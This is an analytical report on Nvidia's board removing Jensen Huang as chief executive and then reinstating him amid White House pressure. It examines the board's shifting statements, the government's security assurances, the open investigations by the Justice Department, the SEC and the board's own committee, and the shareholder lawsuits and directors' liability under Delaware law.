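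Intel's board kept Tan. He met Trump at the White House on 11 August, and Trump afterwards praised his "success and rise". On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10%, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each for a total of $8.9 billion. The money would come from federal grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received.

The sequence makes it look as though Tan kept his job by giving the government a share of the company. That may be unfair, since officials had separate reasons to want something in return for the grants. But the episode showed other chief executives that a president could call for their removal over links to China and drop the demand within days of a private meeting.

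Trump wanted Lip-Bu Tan out as Intel's chief executive while the company's board supported him, but wanted Huang back after Nvidia's board had let him go. Both men faced questions about China, and Trump's opinion of each seems to have depended heavily on personal contact. His supporters could argue that he judged each man on his merits and corrected a mistake about Tan. Even so, boards would have no published standard for predicting when he might intervene next.

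Intel's experience also suggests that a board can resist Trump, at least for a few days. The government's stake in Intel gave it limited formal influence over the company's leadership, because it got no board seat and agreed to vote its shares with the directors, with limited exceptions. At Nvidia, Trump and Vance relied on phone calls and a public post.

US law already has a more orderly way to handle some of these worries. A company that does classified work needs a security clearance, and so does its most senior manager. Officials judge the manager against written criteria, including foreign influence, and a manager they turn down can appeal. A refusal could force the company to choose between its chief executive and its classified contracts, but its directors would still pick any replacement.

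## Why did the board rule out Huang's return and then approve it?

Nvidia's directors have not explained what changed their minds. They let Huang go over his conduct and his honesty with them, and took him back because they were satisfied with his honesty and with what the government told them about national security. They have never withdrawn their statement that he broke the company's rules. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia's shares collapsed within days of their refusal, they had no successor ready, and the White House then gave them an assurance that made it easier to agree.

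### The board's statements

| Date in November | Position on Huang | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The board has confidence in him | No reason to believe that anyone compromised secrets or national security |
| 12 | He has resigned | None |
| 17 | The board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" | His behaviour broke the code of conduct |
| 18 | He is not coming back | His conduct and a "lack of candor" |
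| 23 | The board has reinstated him | His candour and ability to lead; no national security risk |

In its notice of 12 November, Nvidia thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" and described Kress's career. The notice reads like a retirement announcement, and would have given an investor who had missed the news little sign that anything was wrong.

Jones gave the first official reason when he opened the earnings call on 17 November. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) quotes him as saying that Huang had resigned after the disclosure of "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said the directors had accepted the resignation unanimously. Jones was turning down an offer from Huang, who had posted earlier that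 day that he would be "honoured to answer these calls" if the board thought his return was right for the company and the country.

"Does not intend to" is weaker than "will not". Company lawyers like the phrase because an intention can change without making the original statement false. But Jones attached no condition to it, such as the result of the investigation. Nvidia also would not take questions about the departure, according to Global News' *Nvidia slams the door on former CEO amid blowout earnings report* (2026), so nobody on the call could ask him what might change the board's mind.

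Jones was firmer with employees the next day, telling them again that Huang would not return as chief executive, according to a New York Times account that ifeng relays. He also gave them a second reason. Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and two colleagues wrote in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, 2026) that Jones told staff the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor".

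In its statement of 23 November, Nvidia answered only the second complaint. It said the board was satisfied with Huang's candour after "a series of discussions and meetings" with him. It did not mention the code of conduct or give any new facts about what Huang did, what he told the directors in those meetings, or what officials told them about security.

The directors may have been "satisfied" with Huang's candour because they decided that he had never misled them, in which case their first decision was a mistake. Or he may have told them over the weekend everything he had previously held back, in which case he was honest only after losing his job. He has publicly admitted that he broke the code and didn't report his relationship with Alice Huang to the board. He has not publicly admitted misleading the directors, which Sonnenfeld and his colleagues say he did.

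Kahl, who writes about corporate governance, also objects that the board had not cited security as its reason for excluding Huang, so an assurance that he was no security risk could not remove that reason. Kahl is right about what the board said, but perhaps a little unfair to the directors. They had opened an investigation into a foreign intelligence effort four days before he left, and they could hardly have taken him back while they believed he might be compromised. The assurance removed that obstacle, though it didn't give them a reason to reinstate him.

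The most charitable reading is that the directors, like many employers, could forgive a breach of the code but not dishonesty about it. On this reading, once Huang had convinced them that he was being honest, they could impose a milder penalty for the breach and keep him. But on 17 November Jones had given the breach as the reason without mentioning honesty, and the board announced no milder penalty when it took Huang back, though it may have imposed one privately.

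### The directors and their ties to Huang

All ten of the directors who voted counted as independent, but that status doesn't rule out friendship or decades of working together.

Nvidia's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends to stockholders before the annual meeting, lists Jones as a director since 1993, the year Huang and two partners founded the company. Four of the 12 outside directors in the document, including Jones, first joined in the 1990s. According to ifeng, Jones told staff that his long friendship with Huang had made the board's recent decisions especially hard.

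The board has shrunk since then and has some newer members. Stephen Neal, a lawyer, joined in 2019, and John Dabiri, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology, joined in 2020. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chair of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is not on the 2025 list.

A long-serving director who has seen Nvidia nearly fail and recover knows more about its business than a newcomer could learn in a year. But someone who has watched Huang be right for three decades may find it hard to imagine the company without him, or to press him about his private dealings with a customer. The Business Times reported that, even before Trump got involved, critics had said the board lacked the "gravitas" to oversee Nvidia.

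Friendship doesn't explain the reversal very well, though. Jones was just as close to Huang on 17 November, when he refused him. The refusal suggests that the directors thought the problem was serious, since they had personal reasons to be lenient.

### A company without a successor

Kress could run Nvidia for a few months, but the directors had nobody ready to take over permanently, which weakened their position as soon as Huang left. Jones told investors that the board wanted a permanent chief executive quickly but would not rush before finding "exactly the right person". He had no candidate to name, so he was asking investors to wait for months while the shares fell.

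Huang's way of organising the company made a successor harder to find. At most large companies a handful of executives each run a big division, and the board can watch and compare them for years. At Nvidia about 60 people reported directly to Huang. One employee told ifeng that the business he works in, which brings in little of the company's revenue, has no single head. Three senior vice-presidents each run a part of it, and all three reported to Huang. This left Huang as the only person who regularly made decisions across the whole company, so nobody else got much practice at his job.

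TechSpot's *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump, and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* (2026) reports that Nvidia still has no formal succession plan, an approach Huang continues to defend. "What people think succession planning means is flawed," he said. He told employees that his direct reports effectively run their own businesses, which gives the board many candidates instead of one heir and lets it choose whoever suits the company's needs when he leaves.

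He is partly right. A named successor can be the wrong person by the time the job opens, and the executives who are passed over often leave. But the directors had just tried his method. They had 60 internal candidates, yet they reportedly approached the head of Arm. A succession plan can include three or four executives instead of one, all of whom the directors know well, have given broader jobs and could appoint at a day's notice.

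Nvidia is listed on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require companies to have guidelines that cover management succession. It was up to the directors to insist on a succession plan, and they had 33 years to do so.

Huang also said at the meeting, "All day long, this company can run autonomously, and you saw it." If that's true, his absence was less of an emergency than his supporters claimed. He could fairly answer that running Nvidia for eleven days is much easier than deciding what chips it should sell in 2032. But in that case, the eleven days are very weak evidence about whether Nvidia can do without him.

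### Colette Kress's position

As interim chief executive, Kress presented record results, kept the product schedule and tried to stop people leaving. A few minutes into the staff meeting of 18 November, she announced that pay rises and extra stock awards planned for 2027 would come in December 2026, according to ifeng. Employees on the live stream responded with rows of thumbs-up symbols. The announcement suggests that Nvidia's managers took the risk of departures seriously and had ways to reduce it without bringing Huang back.

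Several senior vice-presidents, many of them unfamiliar to staff, spoke after her. Huang used to do all the talking at these meetings, so the company was probably trying to show that it had other leaders.

The participants reportedly kept Kress out of the talks on Huang's return, which was defensible. The board is responsible for choosing the chief executive, and Kress had an interest in the result because she stood to lose the position and could have been a candidate to hold it permanently. Directors often discuss the top job without managers present.

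Kress, who was running Nvidia, knew better than anyone whether customers were cancelling orders or engineers were resigning. Unless the directors asked her separately, they decided that the company needed Huang back without hearing from her. Meanwhile, Huang's allies, who had no responsibility for the company, were in touch with the White House.

Kress's position has been awkward since then. She is again only chief financial officer, and she reports to the man she replaced. Huang and the board have thanked her warmly. But her job sometimes requires her to tell Huang that he can't do something, and the president of the United States helped to reinstate him.

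### What changed between the refusal and the vote

The directors refused to take Huang back on 17 November and again on 18 November, then agreed over the following weekend to reinstate him. Pressure that they resisted on 18 November can explain the reversal only if it later grew.

Pressure from employees and small investors does not explain the reversal well. The petition was already large before the board refused, and by the day after the refusal it had grown only to nearly 200,000 signatures. More than 100,000 signers said they were stockholders. Even if they all were, stockholders vote by the share, and 100,000 people with 50 shares each would own about 0.02% of Nvidia. Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) lists investors and employees, along with Trump, among those who pressed the board. Large investors may well have called the directors privately,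 and their calls would have mattered much more than the petition. Khalil had warned about losing irreplaceable staff, but few people had left.

Nvidia's share price did change. It rose 5.2% in after-hours trading on the evening of the refusal, according to The Straits Times. Most of the rise was probably due to the excellent results, but the directors could reasonably have concluded that investors would accept their decision. Nvidia was worth $3.66 trillion at about the time of the staff meeting and about $3 trillion by Friday's close, a loss of some 18% in roughly two days. Other bad news was also pulling the shares down, but a director who was confident on Tuesday had good reason to doubt by Friday. Trump has said the fall made the board easier to persuade.

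Trump also began to press harder for Huang's return. On 16 November he said he "would not mind" a reinstatement, but the directors ruled it out the next day, so his approval alone did not persuade them. By the weekend he and Vance were contacting them directly. Huang called the idea that this decided the matter "completely untrue" (Ferreira, 2026, *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return*) and told staff that the decision belonged to the directors. But he wasn't a director when they made it, so he can't know what persuaded them. He also has an obvious interest in saying he earned his job back, while Trump has an interest in saying he saved it.

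New information from the government is the only outside influence the board acknowledges. The timing fits, because the directors apparently received the assurance that same weekend. It may have been decisive for a director who wanted Huang back but feared learning later that he was compromised. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why the board chose Huang over the many other executives who pose no security risk.

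The remaining possibility is that the first decision was hasty. Huang was gone four days after the board declared its confidence in him, when its investigators could barely have started. The directors had just vouched for him when they read in a newspaper about a second relationship, which he may not have told them about. They were probably angry as well as worried.

Haste explains the board's decision to rule out Huang's return better than its decision to reinstate him. Jones repeated the refusal a week after the resignation, when the directors had had time to cool down. If they then concluded that they had acted on too few facts, the natural response was to wait for more, but they reinstated Huang before the investigators had finished.

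The falling share price and the weekend campaign therefore best explain the timing, and the failed search explains why the directors were in such a weak position to resist. These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced one another. If the shares had not fallen, Trump would have had less reason to intervene and the directors would have had more reason to resist.

The dates of the board's meetings with Huang would help show whether the White House prompted the directors to reconsider, but Nvidia has said only that there was "a series" of them. If the meetings began on Wednesday or Thursday, before Trump decided to do whatever he could, then the directors were already reconsidering when the White House pressed them. If the first was on Saturday, it would seem much more likely that they talked to Huang because the president wanted them to.

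### The case against the board

Sonnenfeld has never seen a weaker board than Nvidia's, according to the summary of his article. He and his co-authors, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian, object that the directors removed Huang over unusually serious allegations, then reversed the decision before their own investigators could report. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) quotes a prominent governance expert who saw a "lack of courage" in the decision to reverse course. Other experts told CBS News that the reversal damaged the board's credibility and cast doubt on whether Nvidia would enforce its own rules.

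The Yale article compares Huang with chief executives who lost their jobs over misconduct and didn't get them back. Mark Hurd had to leave Hewlett-Packard in 2010 because his expense reports hid his relationship with a contractor. Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 for a consensual affair that broke the code of conduct he had come back to restore. McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee.

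The first two cases closely resemble Nvidia's, because each company also put its chief financial officer in charge while it searched. Boeing took less than four months to hire James McNerney, the head of the manufacturer 3M. Hewlett-Packard chose Léo Apotheker in less than two months and dismissed him after less than a year. So a board can stand by its decision and find a respected successor fairly quickly, but it can also choose badly when it hurries. None of the three departed chief executives was a founder who had run the company since it began, and no president campaigned for them.

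McDonald's directors let Easterbrook leave with valuable stock awards after a short inquiry. The following year they learned of more relationships with employees and sued him, accusing him of lying to the investigators. He eventually returned more than $105 million. Nvidia's directors took a similar risk by judging a chief executive's honesty before learning everything that an investigation might find. Nothing public suggests that there is more to discover about Huang, but the board could have been more confident of that if it had waited a few months.

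Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the directors had in effect chosen to "roll the dice" on the investigation. They will look decisive if its findings are mild, but if the findings are bad, they will have to remove Huang again or explain why they won't. Kahl doubts that they realistically could remove him again. If Kahl is right, the investigation can no longer affect whether Huang stays as chief executive, the decision for which it would have been most useful.

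### The case for the board

The defenders answer that directors work for the stockholders, who had just lost an enormous amount of money. Dan Ives, the technology analyst, thought the board had no choice. A director who agreed with him could have reasoned as follows. Huang had committed a serious breach, but no one had shown that he leaked anything or broke the law. Officials with access to the intelligence were not worried about him. The search was going badly, and the company's value was falling daily. Leaving him out would punish millions of investors and pensioners for his behaviour, and a director shouldn't do that merely to look consistent.

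It's a good argument, since admitting an error after eleven days is better than defending it for a year. Even Kahl accepts that reinstatement may have been the least damaging option on 22 November. He complains that the directors had let Nvidia become so dependent on one man that they had no better option. The rise in Nvidia's shares on 23 November supports the defenders up to a point, but investors who feared losing Huang would have welcomed his return however badly the board had handled it.

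But the board did have other choices. On 12 November it could have put Huang on leave until the investigators reported, with Kress in charge. That would have protected the investigation without ruling out his return, so the directors would have had nothing to reverse. On 22 November they could have brought him back as a technical adviser, or announced that they would decide after the investigation and wanted him back if it cleared him. Any of these might have steadied the shares, at least partly.

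The petition went further than these compromises. According to The Straits Times, it asked the board to restore Huang while the investigation continued, or until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure was in the company's interests. That would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted him out. The directors eventually did roughly what the petition asked.

### The conditions of his return

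Nvidia announced four arrangements alongside the reinstatement, which people often describe as the conditions of Huang's return. The company didn't call them that, and three of them already existed:

- Jones stays as chair, a post he had held since 12 November.
- The committee of independent directors that opened the foreign-intelligence inquiry on 8 November will finish it, and Huang has promised to cooperate.
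- A National Security and Export Control Committee, which the board set up on 17 November, will oversee trade compliance and security risks with help from outside lawyers and advisers.
- Nvidia will hire a chief compliance officer, a new post that reports to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee.

So the compliance officer was the only new one on 23 November. Huang accepted the others unchanged, which still matters a little because he could have asked the board to undo them.

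A separate chair is a real change for Huang, who had never had one. A chair usually sets the board's agenda and can call the directors together without the chief executive. How much this restrains Huang depends on how willing Jones is to use these powers, and Jones is an old friend of Huang's who ruled out his return and then welcomed him back.

The export-control committee looks stronger on paper. When Nvidia announced it, its members were Neal, Dabiri and Nora Johnson, the chair. It has to meet only four times a year, although Nvidia sells chips every day. The company's national security and trade compliance teams were to report to the committee directly, so they could bring bad news to the directors without going through Huang. But they were also to report to Kress, as interim chief executive, on day-to-day operations. Now that Huang is back in the job, they presumably report to him again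 on those matters, and the company hasn't said otherwise.

None of these arrangements takes a decision away from Huang, who can still approve a sale to any customer the law allows. The announcement doesn't require him to tell the board about a personal relationship with a customer's executive, although the code of conduct may already require it. The board also hasn't said what it would do if the investigation goes against him. Huang has volunteered for a 360-degree review, in which colleagues at every level comment on a manager, but he could ignore the results unless the directors also see them.

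The compliance officer could become the strongest check on Huang, because the officer will answer to directors and not to him. That depends on details Nvidia has yet to publish. Huang won't be able to overrule the officer if the committee alone can hire, pay and dismiss the officer, and the officer can hold up a suspicious shipment. If Huang chooses the candidate and sets the budget, the officer will be just another adviser on rules that the general counsel could already explain to him.

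## What did the government's security assurance cover, and which inquiries stayed open?

Senior US officials reportedly told Nvidia's board that the administration did not see Huang as a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges. This assurance did not end any of the inquiries, and in early December the Justice Department and a committee of Nvidia's directors were still investigating. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reportedly was too.

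### What officials told the board

The exact words of the assurance aren't public. Stanciuc, relaying the New York Times, says Vance worked to get the directors assurances about security and criminal charges. NVIDIA acknowledged only "input" from the government about security and did not mention criminal charges. The board itself concluded that Huang's return posed no risk.

Trump has described the government's answer in two ways. He told CNBC that "after a lot of research" officials had answered, "No, it's not a problem", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump assured Nvidia that Jensen Huang posed no national security threat* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. But in the post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed "any risk". The second claim is weaker because officials could make it without having looked into the matter.

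No written assessment seems to have become public, and the main accounts describe conversations. The one government document on the subject that reporters have described is a warning, Rubio's memo of May 2026. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that the memo was highly classified and described Huang as "in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". The memo doesn't necessarily contradict the assurance, because officials could have worried about the relationship in May and decided by November that the danger had passed.

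Trump said he checked with Blanche and Clayton before he recommended Huang's return. Blanche has partly confirmed this. *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open* (Ma, 2026) quotes Blanche referring to "what I knew when I spoke with the president". Clayton seems to have given no similar account. Blanche runs the prosecutors and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so the public has heard from the responsible official about the criminal evidence, but not about the security risk.

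### Four possible meanings

The board could have understood officials to mean that they had no evidence of a crime, that they had no evidence Huang had disclosed anything, that China had no continuing hold over him, or simply that the president did not object to his return.

The public record gives fairly good support to the claim of "no evidence of a crime". Asked on 6 December whether his department had any such evidence against Huang or Nvidia, Blanche said "absolutely not", according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). That goes further than saying Huang was "not facing charges", which is true of every suspect until prosecutors file them, but not as far as Trump's claim that the Justice Department's investigation had "exonerated" Huang. Blanche told CBS that he would "reassess" if new information emerged, and that anyone at Nvidia who had committed a crime would face charges.

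Blanche also said the investigations were not into Nvidia. That makes Trump's claim harder to defend, because investigators can't exonerate someone whose conduct they haven't examined.

The evidence that Huang disclosed nothing is thinner. It is mainly his own sworn denial, and he also acknowledged leaving his electronic devices with Alice Huang, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026). His denial could be honest even if someone had copied data from a phone or laptop without his knowledge. A forensic examination might find traces of copying, but no results are public.

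For a board deciding who should run the company next year, the most important concern is that someone may still have a hold over Jensen Huang. Some of what is known is reassuring. He testified that the relationship ended earlier in 2026, and it is hard to blackmail someone over an affair that is already public. Inquisitr relays a Newsweek report that intelligence officials told congressional staff they had no evidence that China's Ministry of State Security instructed Alice Huang to begin the affair. But the same officials said she had been in contact with one of the ministry's officers since at least spring 2025, when, by Jensen Huang's account, the relationship was still going on.

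CIA director John Ratcliffe sounded less relaxed than Trump at a defence conference on 5 December. He said his agency had identified national security concerns about Alice Huang and passed the case to domestic law enforcement. According to *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also said Jensen Huang should have disclosed the relationship. Ratcliffe did not say Jensen Huang's return was dangerous, so he hasn't contradicted the assurance. But Trump did not name him among the officials he consulted.

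The president clearly has no objection. CNA's *Trump insists Nvidia CEO not a security threat* (2026) reports that in late November he again said Huang was no threat, citing "information I have, which is a lot of information". He didn't say what that information was. Unless officials publish more, outsiders cannot verify the claim that China has no hold over Huang.

### Who is investigating what

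| Investigator | Question | Main powers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Nvidia's independent directors | Did foreign intelligence target Huang, and did his relationship with Alice Huang lead to a breach of US law? | Company records and staff interviews; can't compel outsiders | Open, with no public deadline |
| Justice Department and FBI | Did Megaspeed divert chips to China? | Subpoenas, search warrants, criminal charges | Open; no charges announced against Megaspeed |
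| Justice Department and FBI | Did Alice Huang act illegally as a foreign agent? | The same | Reported on 6 December; no charges |
| SEC | Did Nvidia mislead investors, and is there a problem in its accounts? | Subpoenas and civil lawsuits; no criminal charges | Reportedly open |
| Commerce Department | Did Megaspeed break export controls? | Fines and trade restrictions | Justice now leads the criminal case |
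| Singapore's police | Did Alice Huang make false declarations about servers? | Arrest and criminal investigation | Closed for her in February 2026; cases against others continue |

The investigation of Megaspeed is the oldest. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement it issued with the Department of Justice (2026) on 17 November. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead.

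On 6 December Blanche told CBS that the inquiries were "not investigations into Nvidia". But *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling ABC the same day that "we have investigations going into his company", though not over crimes it might have committed. He probably meant that prosecutors want Nvidia's records and witnesses to build cases against other companies.

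Blanche also said that Nvidia was part of the Megaspeed case as the chips' manufacturer but was "not the targets", Ma reported. The Justice Department's guidelines define a "target" as someone whom substantial evidence links to a crime, and a "subject" as someone whose conduct falls within the scope of the investigation. If Blanche was using "target" in this technical sense, Nvidia could still be a subject, and prosecutors could change its status as they learn more.

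The foreign-agent inquiry is separate, according to CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say*. It concerns two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political and certain other work in the United States for foreign interests to register. Section 951 of the federal criminal code forbids acting in the country as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. CBS could not establish the inquiry's scope or whether it was related to Nvidia's technology.

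This case could be hard to bring even if US intelligence is right about Alice Huang. Both laws concern conduct in the United States, but much of her publicly known activity took place in Singapore and Taiwan. She is reportedly in Beijing, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Blanche said, "I don't even know that she is a spy." If prosecutors never charge her, that alone won't show whether she reported to Chinese intelligence.

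The SEC's reported probe falls outside the assurance because it is civil and concerns investors. It began with whether Nvidia's disclosures misled them. By 20 November it also covered possible accounting problems, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026). The sources didn't say what those problems were.

Of the federal inquiries, the SEC's could lead most directly to Huang's removal without a criminal case. At the SEC's request, a court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of any public company. The SEC has not announced any action against Huang or Nvidia. *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* (Almazora, 2026) reports that California's attorney general was also considering action in mid-November. A federal assurance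 wouldn't bind the state.

Without waiting for a trial, Commerce could put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026), notes that Commerce had not done so by 17 November. Public Trust Tracker, citing unnamed sources in the New York Times, records that Commerce paused its work on Megaspeed in 2025 at the Justice Department's request. Agencies often do this to avoid interfering with a criminal case. The pause was awkward because Nvidia's general counsel had been trying to discuss the case with Commerce's investigators, who declined to meet him. The department maintains that it acted "strictly by the book".

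In February, Singapore's police decided that they had too little evidence about the server declarations, but they may not have seen what American investigators knew. Singapore's government had asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance".

### The board's own inquiry

The directors kept their foreign-intelligence inquiry open after Huang resigned, according to *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. When they reinstated him, they gave no date for finishing it and didn't promise to publish the findings.

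By December Nvidia was also examining whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had led to any violation of US law. Ma reported that the company had delayed its quarterly report to the SEC because of this inquiry. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly report, so Huang has to certify a report delayed by an inquiry into his own conduct. If Nvidia gives proper notice, it can file up to five calendar days late, by 9 December, and still count as on time. A longer delay would suggest that the investigators had found something complicated, though not necessarily something bad.

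### Did the board prejudge the result?

Blanche warned against prejudging anyone. Margaret Brennan, who interviewed him for CBS, answered that Trump had in effect already done so, and that the board had relied on the White House when it reinstated Huang before finishing its own inquiry.

The reinstatement doesn't legally prevent prosecutors from charging Huang, the SEC from suing him, or the directors from removing him. The objection is that a prosecutor who found evidence against Huang would have to contradict President Trump, who has already called Huang exonerated and can dismiss the attorney general. That doesn't mean prosecutors would hide evidence, but it gives people a reason to doubt them if they find none.

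Huang's defenders can reply that a lack of evidence is no reason to keep someone out of his job indefinitely. The Megaspeed inquiry began in 2024, and Blanche wouldn't say when the investigation would end. If Huang had to wait for every agency to finish, he might be out for years without anyone accusing him of a crime. Under that rule, any rival who could start an investigation could remove a chief executive.

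That is a good argument against waiting for the government, but a much weaker one against waiting for the board's own investigators, whose timetable the directors control. The directors could have set a deadline of 60 or 90 days and decided on the evidence they had by then.

Finding nothing is also stronger evidence when the search was thorough. To use invented numbers, suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that an executive's devices leaked secrets. If a hurried search that would detect one real leak in five finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 8%. If a thorough search that would detect four in five finds nothing, it falls to about 2%. Nvidia's outside lawyers had been at work for only about 12 days when the board apparently voted. The government had been investigating for much longer, but had looked mainly at Megaspeed.

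### Can Nvidia investigate its own chief executive?

The inquiry has the usual protections of independent directors and outside lawyers. Many companies investigate a serving chief executive this way, and the results can be credible.

But the committee's members are also judging their own decision to reinstate Huang. The vote was unanimous, and the chair announced that the board had "every confidence" in him. If the members find that he misled them or endangered the company, they will also be reporting that they brought him back too soon.

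Nvidia's employees have a more immediate problem, because those who know most about Huang's dealings with Megaspeed report to him again, and he can affect their pay and careers. Tim Teter, the general counsel, is a likely witness because of his contacts with officials about Alice Huang. So the outside firm should gather records for the inquiry without Nvidia's own lawyers, although in-house lawyers often help with that work.

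Huang held no office at Nvidia between 12 and 23 November. If the investigators copied his company email, examined his devices and interviewed his closest colleagues in that period, his return would matter much less. Nvidia hasn't said whether they did. Huang has testified that he routinely deleted text messages, so the investigators may also need the copies on other people's phones.

The SEC and prosecutors can later demand the same records, so the committee has a strong reason not to overlook anything in them. But the committee can't compel Alice Huang or Megaspeed to answer questions, and it has no right to see classified intelligence. It will probably have to ask the administration, whose assurance helped to reinstate Jensen Huang, whether a foreign service targeted him.

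## What legal and insurance exposure do Nvidia's directors face?

Nvidia's outside directors will probably not have to pay anything themselves. Delaware law protects directors who make an honest mistake, and Nvidia reportedly has up to $950 million of insurance for its directors and officers. The company and Huang are more exposed because investors are suing them over their statements about Megaspeed, and Nvidia has no insurance for its own share of those claims.

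### The lawsuits so far

Stockholders had filed at least four suits by 4 December:

| Suit | Court and filing date | Defendants | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kistenmacher v. NVIDIA*, class action | Federal court, Northern California, 9 November | Nvidia and Huang | Misleading statements about Megaspeed; undisclosed relationships |
| Derivative suit | The same court, 11 November | Huang and the directors | Failure to oversee the business and Huang |
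| *Schnipper v. Huang*, derivative suit | The same court, 18 November | Huang, Kress, current and former directors | False proxy statements, breach of fiduciary duty, waste |
| *Jennis v. Huang*, derivative suit | Delaware Court of Chancery, 4 December | Huang and the directors | Concealing the relationship; rehiring Huang |

Investors in a securities class action sue for their own losses, while a stockholder who brings a derivative suit sues on Nvidia's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

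According to Levine's *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (2026), the proposed class in *Kistenmacher* is everyone who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask to lead the case. No outside director is a defendant.

Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a derivative suit, apparently the one filed on 11 November, in which the plaintiff also accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades. The directors and executives would have a good defence if they had scheduled the sales long in advance, as executives often do.

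Nvidia is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware (AsiaOne, *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, 2026). Delaware law therefore governs the directors' duties, even in the California suits.

### The vote to bring Huang back

Only the Delaware suit directly challenges the reinstatement. Rob Jennis, trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, argues that the directors should have waited for their investigators and not given in to Trump, ifeng reports.

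The plaintiff's main obstacle is the business judgment rule, which clearly covers a board's choice of chief executive. Delaware judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. Unless the plaintiff can overcome that presumption, the judge won't consider whether the decision was wise.

Jennis could argue that the directors were not properly informed, since their own inquiry was unfinished. But he would have to show gross negligence. The classic example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no documents. Nvidia's directors seem to have done considerably more, since they met Huang several times and asked the government about security.

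The directors would probably not have to pay damages even if a plaintiff proved gross negligence. Delaware's legislature responded to *Van Gorkom* by letting companies adopt exculpation clauses, charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and nearly every large Delaware company has one. These clauses don't cover disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal profit, so a plaintiff seeking damages from directors has to prove one of those.

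Jennis therefore alleges that at least half of the 11 directors can't act independently of Huang. He also needs this allegation because the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, and a stockholder can take over that decision only if at least half of the directors could not judge it fairly. With 11 directors, that means Huang and five others.

Long service and ordinary friendship usually do not disqualify a director, though Delaware's Supreme Court has disqualified one who owed his career to the chief executive's family. Jennis also argues that the unanimous vote proves the board follows Huang's orders. That is weak evidence, because the directors had also accepted his resignation unanimously.

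Trump's involvement could help either side. Kahl points out that the duty of loyalty forbids directors to act at the bidding of outsiders, so Trump's boast that the board did what "we wanted" is useful to Jennis. But *Nvidia and Board Still Face Legal Risks After Jensen Huang's Return* (Hals, 2026) cites legal experts who think Trump's statement about national security could strengthen the directors' defence, since they can say they asked the people who had the intelligence.

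A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, but only on experts chosen by or for the company, and the attorney general doesn't easily fit that description. The attorney general's assurance would still be evidence of good faith. A director who gave in to Trump because she feared for Nvidia's export licences may have been acting in Nvidia's interest.

Jennis also has to show that the reinstatement harmed Nvidia, whose shares jumped when it was announced. He suggests that the damages might include a $290 billion share repurchase plan, which the board authorised last year when, he argues, Huang's concealment had inflated the price. Nvidia would have lost money only on shares it had already bought at an inflated price. If it had spent $20 billion on shares that were 5% too expensive, it would have overpaid by about $1 billion. But the concealment would have caused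 that loss, not the decision to rehire Huang.

### Oversight of export compliance

Claims that the directors failed to oversee Nvidia's chip sales put them at greater risk, because the exculpation clause doesn't cover bad faith. The standard comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious legal risks to their attention. They can be personally liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore its warnings. Kahl notes that these claims rarely succeed.

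*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made oversight claims against directors easier to bring when the risk is central to the business. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell had food-safety procedures and government inspections, but its board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, reasoning that compliance work by managers was not enough if the directors had no way of following it.

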